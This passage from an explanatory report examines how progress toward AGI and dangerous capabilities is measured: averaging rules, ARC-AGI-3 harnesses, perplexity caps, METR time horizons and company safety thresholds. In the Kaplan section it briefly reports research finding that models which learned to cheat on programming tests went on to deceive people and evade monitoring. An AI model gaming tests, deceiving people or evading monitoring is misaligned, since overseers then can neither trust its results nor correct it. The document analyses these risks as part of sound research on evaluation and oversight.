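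These scores are out of date. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, and no score for GPT-6 or any other 2026 model seems to have been published. Anyone could produce one, because the paper specifies abilities to test rather than a fixed set of questions, and people can assess a system by hand with the best tests available. The lack of fixed questions makes the standard harder to train for than a published benchmark, but it also means that two assessors could give the same model different totals.

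The total depends on a rule for combining the domains, and the paper's rule is a plain average. Imagine a system that is perfect in nine domains but can't store any new memories. Its average is

(9 × 100 + 0) / 10 = 90 per cent.

A geometric mean multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root. Written as fractions, the same scores give

(1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 0)^(1/10) = 0.

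The system is either nine tenths of the way to AGI or nowhere at all. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), a reply to the paper, explores the rules in between with a general formula,

M = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

where the s are the domain scores and p controls how far strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. With p = 1 this is the plain average, and as p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean. For the system without memory the formula reduces to 0.9^(1/p), which gives 81 per cent at p = 0.5 and 35 per cent at p = 0.1. GPT-5 drops from 57 to 49 per cent at p = 0.5.

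The reply's case for penalising gaps is that an extreme deficiency in one domain usually leaves a person seriously impaired. Someone who couldn't form new memories could know all of medicine and still be unable to look after a patient from one day to the next. But the geometric mean penalises gaps too heavily. If the imagined system scored 1 per cent on memory storage instead of 0, its overall score would jump from 0 to 63 per cent, though hardly anyone using it would notice the improvement.

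The choice of rule makes no difference to the paper's official standard, since each of these averages reaches 100 per cent only when all ten domains do. With a lower pass mark, the choice can change the result. If the pass mark is 90 per cent, a system with no long-term memory but full marks in the other nine domains counts as AGI by the plain average, but scores zero by the geometric mean.

There will be pressure to accept a lower mark, because many well-educated adults would not get 100 per cent either. One sample question, for example, asks for the molecular geometry of sulfur tetrafluoride. The paper aims to test abilities that well-educated adults frequently have, but DeepMind's researchers complain that existing attempts to measure progress towards AGI, including this one, lack robust comparisons with people. Giving the questions to a few hundred graduates would show what well-educated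 adults score.

The score also leaves out specialised professional knowledge and physical skill, and its designers don't offer it as a forecast of automation. A system could therefore reach 100 per cent without meeting the definition in OpenAI's charter, which is about paid work.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the two scores of GPT-6 Astra

The 2025 models did worst at learning something new, which is the ability ARC-AGI-3 is meant to test. Earlier versions of the benchmark used static puzzles on coloured grids. The third puts the system in an unfamiliar interactive environment without instructions in words. The system has to try actions, see what they do, work out the goal and plan how to reach it, and knowing many facts is not much help.

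AGI Society reports that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, tested GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserved its reasoning between requests. ARC Prize also found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the levels.

The difference comes from what a model retains between moves. On each move, the harness sends the model a request with the state of the game, and the model reasons privately and returns an action. The standard harness is the same for every company's models and does not carry the private reasoning of OpenAI's models over to the next request. For example, the model might work out on its fifth move that stepping on a red tile reverses the controls. If that conclusion existed only in its private reasoning, the model would have to infer it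 again on the sixth move from whatever the harness still showed it. The adapter keeps the conclusion. According to Huxiu, it also compresses earlier exploration so that the model can keep using it during a long game.

Huxiu's commentary treats 62.7 per cent as closer to the ability of the model by itself and 99.9 per cent as the ability of a complete, specially optimised system. It argues that both scores are real but not interchangeable. However, no model plays the game by itself. The lower score also depends on a harness, the standard one, which discards useful work.

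If a capability is what a system can do when someone uses it well, 99.9 per cent is the better measure of it. According to AGI Society, the adapter preserves the model's own reasoning between moves, and the people in the human baseline also kept their thoughts between moves. This is different from giving the model hints about the games. If the adapter had contained a list of common game rules, whoever wrote the list would deserve part of the credit.

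The lower score is still useful for comparing companies, because all their models get the same treatment, and it is a fair guide for customers whose own software also discards the reasoning. But equal treatment can disadvantage a model that depends on private reasoning more than its rivals do. Because the same model would fail an 85 per cent pass mark with one harness and pass with the other, anyone who sets a threshold on such a benchmark has to name the harness beforehand.

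Burnell and colleagues also favour testing the whole system, partly because companies often don't disclose its parts and the parts may not be separable. They concede that this makes the model's apparent intelligence depend on the harness, as though a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. Some tools would also invalidate particular tests. If a system can search the web while answering history questions, the test measures how well it searches rather than what it remembers. Letting a system keep its own reasoning is much less of a problem in a test of exploration, though it would matter a great deal in a test of memory.

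Even a score of 99.9 per cent measures only one kind of learning, and ARC Prize warns that saturating the benchmark does not prove AGI. Astra's other results are far less even, with 97.6 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath but only 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench, which Huxiu describes as closer to real office processes. AGI Society compares Astra against many other proposed tests, from Turing's imitation game to ten tasks set by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, and concludes that no empirical test of AGI is generally accepted.

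### Perplexity, a yardstick without tasks

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed measuring how well a model predicts text. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness an intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of text. Following the mathematics, for instance, helps a model predict the last line of a proof. A better predictor should therefore be more capable, and developers could use prediction quality to agree on limits.

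The calculation starts with tokens, the words and pieces of words into which a model divides text. For each token in a test document, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. ai.engineer's *Pretraining and midtraining* gives the standard measure of error, called the loss:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xₜ | all earlier tokens)

N is the number of tokens, and p is the probability the model assigned to the correct token. Perplexity is e^L, where L is the loss, so the loss is also called log-perplexity.

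Suppose a document has three tokens, "the cat slept", and a model gives them probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average is 1.39. The model's perplexity is e^1.39, or 4, which means its average uncertainty is the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI measured 13 of its models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists log-perplexities of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics. The typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gave to the correct token therefore rose from 37 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 47 per cent for the last of these.

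Progress on this measure has become much faster. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated for METR that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity between 0.70 and 0.68. Falling from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

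Pachocki proposes common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until people can understand and monitor AI well enough. A company could at least calculate perplexity without recruiting people or writing exam questions. Altman and Brockman called for limits on superintelligence eight days after Pachocki's proposal.

But nobody knows in advance which capabilities a given number corresponds to. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, says that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. Pachocki concedes that perplexity is detached from evaluations people can act on. His forecast for 0.70 to 0.68 gives exact numbers but doesn't specify what would count as a "transformative" capability.

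Perplexity is also difficult to compare between companies, because their models divide text into tokens differently. If one model treats the word "unbelievable" as a single token and gives it a probability of 1/8, its perplexity for that word is 8. If another model splits the word into three tokens and gives each a probability of 1/2, the whole word still has a probability of 1/8, but the perplexity per token is 2. Calculating the error per character would solve this problem, though the companies would still need to use the same test text.

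### Kaplan's reply

Anthropic answered on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but gave three reasons against basing a limit on it.

His first objection is that loss covers only pretraining, where a model learns to predict text. It leaves out reinforcement learning, where developers reward the model for results such as a correct answer or a working program. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary, gives the figures for OpenAI's models. The right-hand column is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

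| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI's models gained 22 points on the index from GPT-4o to o3 with almost no change in loss, and three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet rose from 130 to 140 at nearly the same loss. GPT-4.5 is the strongest case against basing a threshold on loss, because a threshold needs a measure that at least ranks systems correctly. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scores 12 points higher on the index.

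Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, uses open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download, to estimate how much progress could continue under a cap. Among models with the same base perplexity, the capability index rose about 52 per cent as fast as among the best open-weight models overall, with a likely range of 35 to 75 per cent. If leading companies' models behaved the same way, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure they would, particularly if a cap left companies with no other way to improve.

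Kaplan also objects that companies could shift the figure by changing the training mix or the evaluation format. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of an extremely capable model that never writes the letter Z. If the test text contains a Z, the model gives the correct token a probability of zero and its perplexity is infinite, by the same arithmetic that reduced the geometric mean to zero when one domain was empty. An auditor would notice the missing letter, but might struggle to decide whether an unusual training method was a trick or an honest improvement.

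The third objection is that a cap could make AI more dangerous by pushing companies towards reinforcement learning. A model that earns rewards for passing tests may learn to cheat on them. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on Kaplan's post, cites Anthropic's November 2025 finding that models which learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring in other situations.

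Larsen and colleagues accept most of the criticisms of a perplexity limit but would still welcome one, because it would slow development and companies could add further limits later. They worry that reinforcement learning on existing models might be enough to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. Companies would also keep finding better training methods during a pause, and could catch up very quickly once it ended. Larsen and colleagues want a reasonable third party to apply the limit, a role that Pachocki's post doesn't assign to anyone.

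### Why the measures diverge

Perplexity and the capability indexes differ on when progress sped up, as well as on particular models. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the Epoch index began rising about 90 per cent faster in April 2024, while the perplexity of OpenAI's models hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. In 2026 perplexity began to fall steeply, but neither Epoch's index nor METR's own showed a matching break in its trend.

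On 5 December, three METR researchers, Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich, proposed an explanation for the gap between perplexity and the capability indexes (summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). They suggest that models differ both in how well they predict a single token and in how well they use many tokens to solve a problem. Perplexity captures only the first, while the indexes capture both because models may write as much as they need to while working on a benchmark.

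Perplexity does not measure whether a model can notice and correct its own mistakes, because researchers calculate it by showing the model the true preceding text at every step, never the model's own earlier output. Correcting mistakes can matter a lot in real work. If a model gets each step of a ten-step calculation right 90 per cent of the time, it finishes correctly in 35 per cent of cases. If it learns to catch and repair half of its mistakes, it finishes correctly in 60 per cent of cases, even though its perplexity may not change.

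On this account, OpenAI's models improved up to 2025 mainly by making better use of their tokens, and more of the improvement has since come from better prediction. That would fit both sets of charts, but it is still a hypothesis, published in a series of notes that METR reviews less thoroughly than its reports. The break in OpenAI's curve is also uncertain. The acceleration ranges from fourfold to tenfold depending on how one fits the trend, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's test sample is small. Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly.

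Kaplan would track several things together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Companies would then need a rule for when the measures give different results, and the right rule depends on the threshold's purpose. A cautious safety limit would apply as soon as any one measure exceeded its set level, while a claim to have built AGI would be convincing only if the system passed on all of them.

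## How well does task length measure progress towards these capabilities?

METR's time horizon measures an AI system's ability in hours of skilled human work, which is much easier to picture than a perplexity or an index score. Many forecasts are based on it. People frequently share the chart of its growth, and Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that they often mean AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. The chart supports that conclusion only if long horizons also hold outside software, at success rates an employer would accept and under ordinary working conditions.

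### From timed tasks to a curve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method, which starts with a collection of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Each task has complete instructions and clear criteria that a program can check.

METR then times professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, on each task. It generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI and asks them to work as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

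Next, METR puts the model in a harness and runs it on every task, usually six to eight times. Each attempt either passes or fails, and reviewers look for attempts that passed by cheating. Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, the same S-shape that Epoch's index assumes, to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a human, and β controls how quickly p falls as t increases. The values of h and β are those that best fit the passes and failures. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50 per cent time horizon.

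The horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. News reports often wrongly describe it as how long an AI can work by itself. A two-hour horizon means a success rate of about 50% across two-hour tasks, not a 50% chance on each one. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

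### How far the horizon falls when failure matters

Few employers would keep someone who failed at half of their assignments. Rearranging the formula gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the longest measured horizon in March 2026, at 11 hours 59 minutes (719 minutes) according to a METR research note. The note also implies an 80 per cent horizon of a little over an hour, which corresponds to a β of about 0.6. With p at 0.8, the bracket is 1/4, and 719 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) is about 71 minutes. Requiring an 80 per cent success rate instead of 50 per cent therefore shortens the horizon about tenfold.

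The same calculation works for GPT-5, whose 80 per cent horizon was 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). The last three rows of the table are calculated from the formula, not measured.

| Required success rate | GPT-5 (August 2025) | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 hours 17 minutes | 11 hours 59 minutes |
| 80% | 25 minutes | about 71 minutes |
| 90% | 9 minutes | 18 minutes |
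| 95% | 4 minutes | 5 minutes |
| 99% | 29 seconds | 20 seconds |

If the bottom row were right, the newer model would be worse than the older one wherever failure has serious consequences, despite a 50 per cent horizon five times as long. METR had changed its tasks and calculations slightly between the two results, but the more likely explanation is that the formula doesn't work at such high success rates. METR doesn't publish 99 per cent horizons. To measure them, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken ones would ruin the result. If the scoring program wrongly failed correct work on two tasks in a hundred, a perfect model would score only 98 per cent.

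A different curve would give a very different answer. The philosopher Toby Ord once suggested that an AI has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, which would give it a half-life, like a radioactive atom. With a half-life of 12 hours, it would have an 80 per cent chance of success on tasks of almost four hours and a 99 per cent chance on tasks of ten minutes, thirty times as long as in the table. Ord later concluded that the risk of failure probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a horizon curve can't establish such a decline, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, each with a constant risk, can produce the same curve.

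Repeated attempts are more informative. If every attempt at a task of a given length had the same independent chance of success, requiring four successes out of four would cut GPT-5's 50 per cent horizon almost eightfold. According to work that Zhao cites, the average cut across models is only about 2.3-fold. Attempts at the same task mostly succeed or fail together, which means that much of an AI's unreliability comes from differences between tasks rather than chance differences between attempts. An employer who could tell which tasks the AI reliably completes could use it for much longer work than the 80 per cent horizon suggests, but Mollick complained that with jagged models this often takes an expert.

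### Running out of long tasks

Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026). In January 2026, METR expanded the collection from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31, according to *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). None took longer than 30 hours. Within months, the best models were near the top of this range, and METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours on these tasks are unreliable.

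With so few long tasks, the estimates become very uncertain. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon*, a LessWrong discussion of METR's first result for that model, quotes a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. One commenter pointed out an odd result: the model had solved about a quarter of the tasks lasting two to four hours but about half of those lasting four to sixteen. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The upper end is more than twice the length of the longest task.

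A few tasks can change the result substantially. About 15 per cent of the tasks are public, and leaving them out cuts Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks. The difference came almost entirely from a few optimisation problems, a type of problem that Opus 4.6 is particularly good at.

Longer tasks also cost more to time. Four people who attempt a 40-hour task must be paid for 160 hours of skilled work, as much as one professional does in a month, and some of them may not finish. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR had no valid measurements for 29 per cent of the 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate instead. According to METR's research note, four in five such estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. A task listed at eight hours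 could therefore take two hours or thirty-two.

Some of these errors make AI look better than it is, and others make it look worse. When length estimates are noisy, the tasks that appear longest are disproportionately ones whose length was overestimated. The METR note suggests that correcting for this might lower the best models' 50 per cent horizons by about 30 per cent, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 per cent. But METR averages only successful human attempts, which leaves out people who worked for a long time and failed. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) counted those attempts, which raised AI horizons by 28 to 47 per cent.

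The choice of curve also matters, because it can make a model's estimated horizon fall when its results improve. The METR note reports that changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes lowered its 50 per cent horizon from 12 hours to 9, while almost doubling its 80 per cent horizon to over two hours. The 50 per cent horizon fell because the curve has only one slope. A few careless failures on very short tasks flatten the whole curve, which keeps it higher for very long tasks.

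Because researchers can't time people afresh for every new benchmark, *BRIDGE* (2026), a technical paper, proposes estimating a task's difficulty from how well AI models do on it, then converting that difficulty into human time using tasks that people have already done. This would be much cheaper. But the time horizon is appealing because its human times are independent of AI, and these estimates would not be. The conversion would also be least certain for tasks longer than any that people had been timed on.

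The estimated speed of the trend is more reliable than any single horizon estimate. ErnestScribbler's variations changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent, even though a systematic error in human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and the horizons still double at the same rate. An error that grows with task length would be more serious. It could arise if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people, but ErnestScribbler had no data to check whether it did.

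Some doublings can be harder to achieve than others, even if the doubling time is reliable. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed results for 26 AI models and found that tasks of between 2 and 30 minutes differ little in how hard they are for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

### The November 2026 update

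On 20 November, METR replaced the exhausted collection with one that includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. That is about three and a half eight-hour days, although *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) repeats a description of it as about a working week. Models still fail half the time at that length. Horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or increasing tenfold each year.

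The results were weaker on tasks that need judgment. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, as its own researchers do, and the staff who graded the designs found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

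Models are also improving at this work. A year earlier, METR rated their evaluation designs "clearly below the bar", whereas newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar". Work can evidently clear that bar without being useful to METR. Nobody can yet express this improvement as a doubling time, because there are few such tasks and their scores depend on opinion.

The update added tasks long enough for current models but worsened the shortage of measured human times. Faisal reports that the human times in the new collection are mostly estimates. The 27-hour figure therefore depends largely on how long METR thinks people would take.

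### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

Critics object that METR's tasks are unlike most people's jobs, and METR largely agrees. Its tasks are self-contained, clearly specified and automatically scored, while most jobs involve other people and results that no program can grade. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of only running automatic checks, which can all pass even when a colleague couldn't maintain the code.

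The people METR times are also new to each task. METR compares them to a new hire or a freelance contractor, who might spend a day learning what a long-serving employee already knows. A model with an eight-hour horizon therefore has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a newcomer eight hours but might take an experienced employee only two.

The focus on software is a separate limitation. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels, so progress isn't confined to programming. But it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If the software horizon is 27 hours, a horizon a hundred times shorter is about 16 minutes, and one a thousand times shorter is about a minute and a half.

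AI may also be improving faster in some fields than in others. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found recent acceleration mainly in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically. Epoch warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way in other kinds of work. Pachocki's account of training predicts this pattern, and METR's results on judgment are consistent with it.

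### What the companies' own data show

Companies that use their own agents every day can measure performance on real assignments. In November 2026, OpenAI published data from its research staff and acknowledged that its models do worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46 per cent of two-to-four-hour research tasks by themselves. They succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 per cent of complex programming tasks on inference (running finished models).

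In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the author and investor Ramez Naam (2026) compared data of this kind with the METR chart, using horizons at 80 per cent success. His ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes on OpenAI's internal tasks and 9 minutes on Google's, while Faisal gives an adjusted figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI. Estimates for the same models based on the METR chart were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. For the best model available on 1 September, the estimate was 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's.

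Naam's OpenAI figure is consistent with the 46 per cent that Udinmwen reports. On a logarithmic scale, the middle of the two-to-four-hour range is about 170 minutes. If success on OpenAI's tasks falls with task length as it did for Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks, a 46 per cent success rate at 170 minutes implies a 50 per cent horizon of about 130 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of about 13 minutes. With GPT-5's steeper curve, the 80 per cent horizon would be about 25 minutes. The Google figure is based on Naam's reading of the company's model card for Gemini 4 Argon.

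The other half of the comparison is weaker, because the long horizons that Naam criticises were extrapolated from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, not measured by METR. The 26.7 hours for September is an 80 per cent horizon, yet in November METR measured at most 27 hours at 50 per cent. If moving from 50 to 80 per cent shortens the horizon on the new tasks by the same factor as it did for GPT-5 or Opus 4.6, METR's 80 per cent figure would be about three to five hours. That is 13 to 25 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, which is still a very large gap but much smaller than Naam's headline figure of 133 times.

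Part of the remaining gap may come from whose time is measured, since a task that takes an hour for an OpenAI researcher who knows the code could take one of METR's contractors a day. Some assignments may also be impossible, and if one in four were, no agent could succeed at 80 per cent of them. Naam responds to this objection in an addendum. Employees also give agents harder work as the agents improve, which could keep an internal horizon low while the models get better. This would weaken Naam's argument that the gap is growing, which relies on the slow rise in OpenAI's internal horizon between June and October.

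These points don't justify the reading of the chart that Naam criticises. Most jobs include unclear and even impossible requests, and employers want to know how an agent copes with them. But agents can also do some tasks that are longer than his 12 minutes. OpenAI says its automated research intern can handle some tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent can do that and still fail at one in five 15-minute assignments, because its success depends so heavily on the task.

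Both companies' data cover a single industry, and there is little to compare them with. Naam complains that Anthropic has published nothing as detailed. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

### From a horizon to "any remote job"

A time horizon meets more of the requirements for a threshold than any of the companies' predictions do. It specifies the tasks, the people AI is compared with, the success rate and the tools, and METR acts as an outside judge. This makes it a good measure of progress on well-specified software tasks. The claim that AI "can do any remote job" is broader. It covers every kind of computer work, so it depends on the tasks AI does worst.

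It isn't obvious how long a time horizon a remote job requires, because a year's employment is about 2,000 hours but is rarely one 2,000-hour task. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one. Someone who answers customers' emails may never do anything that takes longer than ten minutes. For that job, a horizon of 27 hours at a 50 per cent success rate is far longer than necessary, and the employer needs to know how often the system gets a ten-minute task badly wrong. A system would need a long horizon to do the work of an engineer who spends three months tracking down faults in a complex system, where each repair reveals another problem.

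An AI that can do each short piece of work may still fail to do them all in sequence. In four experiments with two openly available models, Zhao asked for either a certain number of steps or twice as many, and compared accuracy on the early steps that both versions shared. Accuracy was lower in the longer version every time. Much of the drop came from the longer lists that the models had to read. The tasks were artificial, but long projects also involve a lot of material to keep track of.

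A short horizon is therefore more conclusive than a long one. In early 2025, the best models failed at half of the tidy software tasks that took a person an hour, even though software was one of AI's strongest fields. That was good evidence that no AI could do every remote job. A horizon of 27 hours removes that evidence but doesn't show that an AI can do every remote job, because a model with that horizon could still be unable to negotiate with a supplier or judge which research idea is worth a year's work.

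To test the claim about remote jobs directly, researchers would have to sample real assignments, including vague ones, from many occupations and give them to both AI systems and experienced employees. The people who normally receive such work would have to judge the results, with the required success rate fixed beforehand. OpenAI's and Google's internal records are a step towards this for AI research, though each company is measuring its own product.

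## How do companies decide that a dangerous capability has arrived?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks that link thresholds for a few dangerous capabilities to responses, such as tighter security or a delayed release. These capabilities include helping with biological and chemical weapons and automating AI research. Each company wrote its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has reached them. Predictions of powerful AI, by contrast, don't commit a company to any particular response once the AI exists.

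### How the frameworks work

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels for each danger, High and Critical. OpenAI will not release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development, whether or not it plans to release the model, because a model with that level of hacking ability, for example, could do damage from inside the company. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a separate document for regulators, published in May, that this framework remained the foundation of its approach.

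Anthropic began with a stricter rule in 2023. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first Responsible Scaling Policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pausing if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level.

A rewrite in February 2026 ended that arrangement. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company plans to do itself from the stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry, and doesn't commit the company to taking the stricter measures on its own. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay if it has a clear lead with a model above its AI research threshold and cannot make a strong argument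 that the catastrophic risk is contained.

Anthropic's tests have also become less fixed. Its 2023 policy required a safety margin large enough that a model would stay below the threshold even after a sixfold increase in effective computing power. Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024 because the science of testing was not mature enough to support it, and admitted that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish the margin (Anthropic, 2026). Since then, its staff have had to argue that a model is far enough from a threshold, using whatever tests seem best at the time. Anthropic explained that tests chosen in advance may miss new dangers or raise false alarms, and that its best tests changed too often for the board to approve each one.

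### Three biology thresholds on the checklist

All three companies have a threshold for AI that helps non-experts make dangerous weapons. The table applies the checklist for a usable threshold to each, omitting the date because these thresholds are not predictions. Italics mark wording that leaves the decision to judgment. Google DeepMind's wording comes from the September 2025 revision of its Frontier Safety Framework.

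| To be settled | Anthropic, non-novel weapons | OpenAI, High level for biology | Google DeepMind, first uplift level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Obtaining and using weapons with *serious potential* for *catastrophic* damage | Creating known biological or chemical threats | Chosen scenarios that end in harm on a *severe* scale |
| People | Those with a *basic* technical background, such as a science degree | Anyone with a *basic* relevant technical background | Actors with *low to medium* resources |
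| Success rate | AI helps *significantly* | AI gives *meaningful* help | AI adds to the expected harm |
| Cost and speed | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Tools and help | Not stated | Compared with the tools of 2021 | Not stated |
| Judge | Anthropic's chief executive and its responsible scaling officer | OpenAI's leaders, with advice from an internal group | Google |

The companies describe fairly well the people AI might help to make such a weapon, but they say almost nothing about how often those people would succeed. Suppose that one in a thousand science graduates who tried would succeed without AI, and three in a thousand would succeed with it. AI would triple the success rate, which sounds significant, but only two more people in a thousand would succeed. Anthropic doesn't say whether the ratio or the difference matters.

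The comparison also needs a baseline. OpenAI compares a model with the tools available in 2021, so all of a new model's help counts, even if older models already give the same help. Anthropic names no baseline for this threshold. If it compared each new model with the tools people already had, the extra help might look small every year while the total kept growing.

### Anthropic's two biology decisions

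Anthropic has a higher and much more exact threshold for novel weapons, which it reworded in May 2026. The weapon must be capable of harm comparable to that of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches the threshold if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few hundred world-leading specialists otherwise needed to develop such a weapon. Anthropic's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top universities. The baseline is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Nobody can safely run this test in full, so Anthropic still has to infer the answer from tests of separate skills.

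In September 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a document on a model's abilities and risks, in which it treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower threshold. In November it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the higher one. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in his commentary *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, but doubted that such tests would catch a sudden jump in ability before it happened.

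If Anthropic is wrong about Opus 5.5, it will have needlessly blocked harmless questions from some biologists, but if it is wrong about Mythos 5.2, it will have gone without the extra protections it planned for a model that can replace rare experts.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence on what novices can do with AI. In this randomised trial, 153 novices attempted a core set of biology tasks in a real laboratory. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the set, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The difference was not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily explain it.

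So few people finished in either group that the trial could not have detected a modest benefit. It would have had an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect only if more than one in five of the people with AI had finished. The researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical single task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from a quarter less likely to more than twice as likely. The result is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into competent laboratory workers within the trial. It does not show whether they helped the few unusually able people, who matter most for this kind of danger. The trial also didn't test anything like Mythos 5.2, which is more than a year newer.

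The danger also depends on whether the safeguards work. Anthropic's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers. A commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), points out that the company raised its risk rating for non-novel weapons, though not above "low", after disclosing a gap in its classifiers that no one there had noticed for eleven months. Because of the gap, the risk had been higher than Anthropic thought, even if it had judged the models' abilities perfectly.

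### What counts as automating AI research

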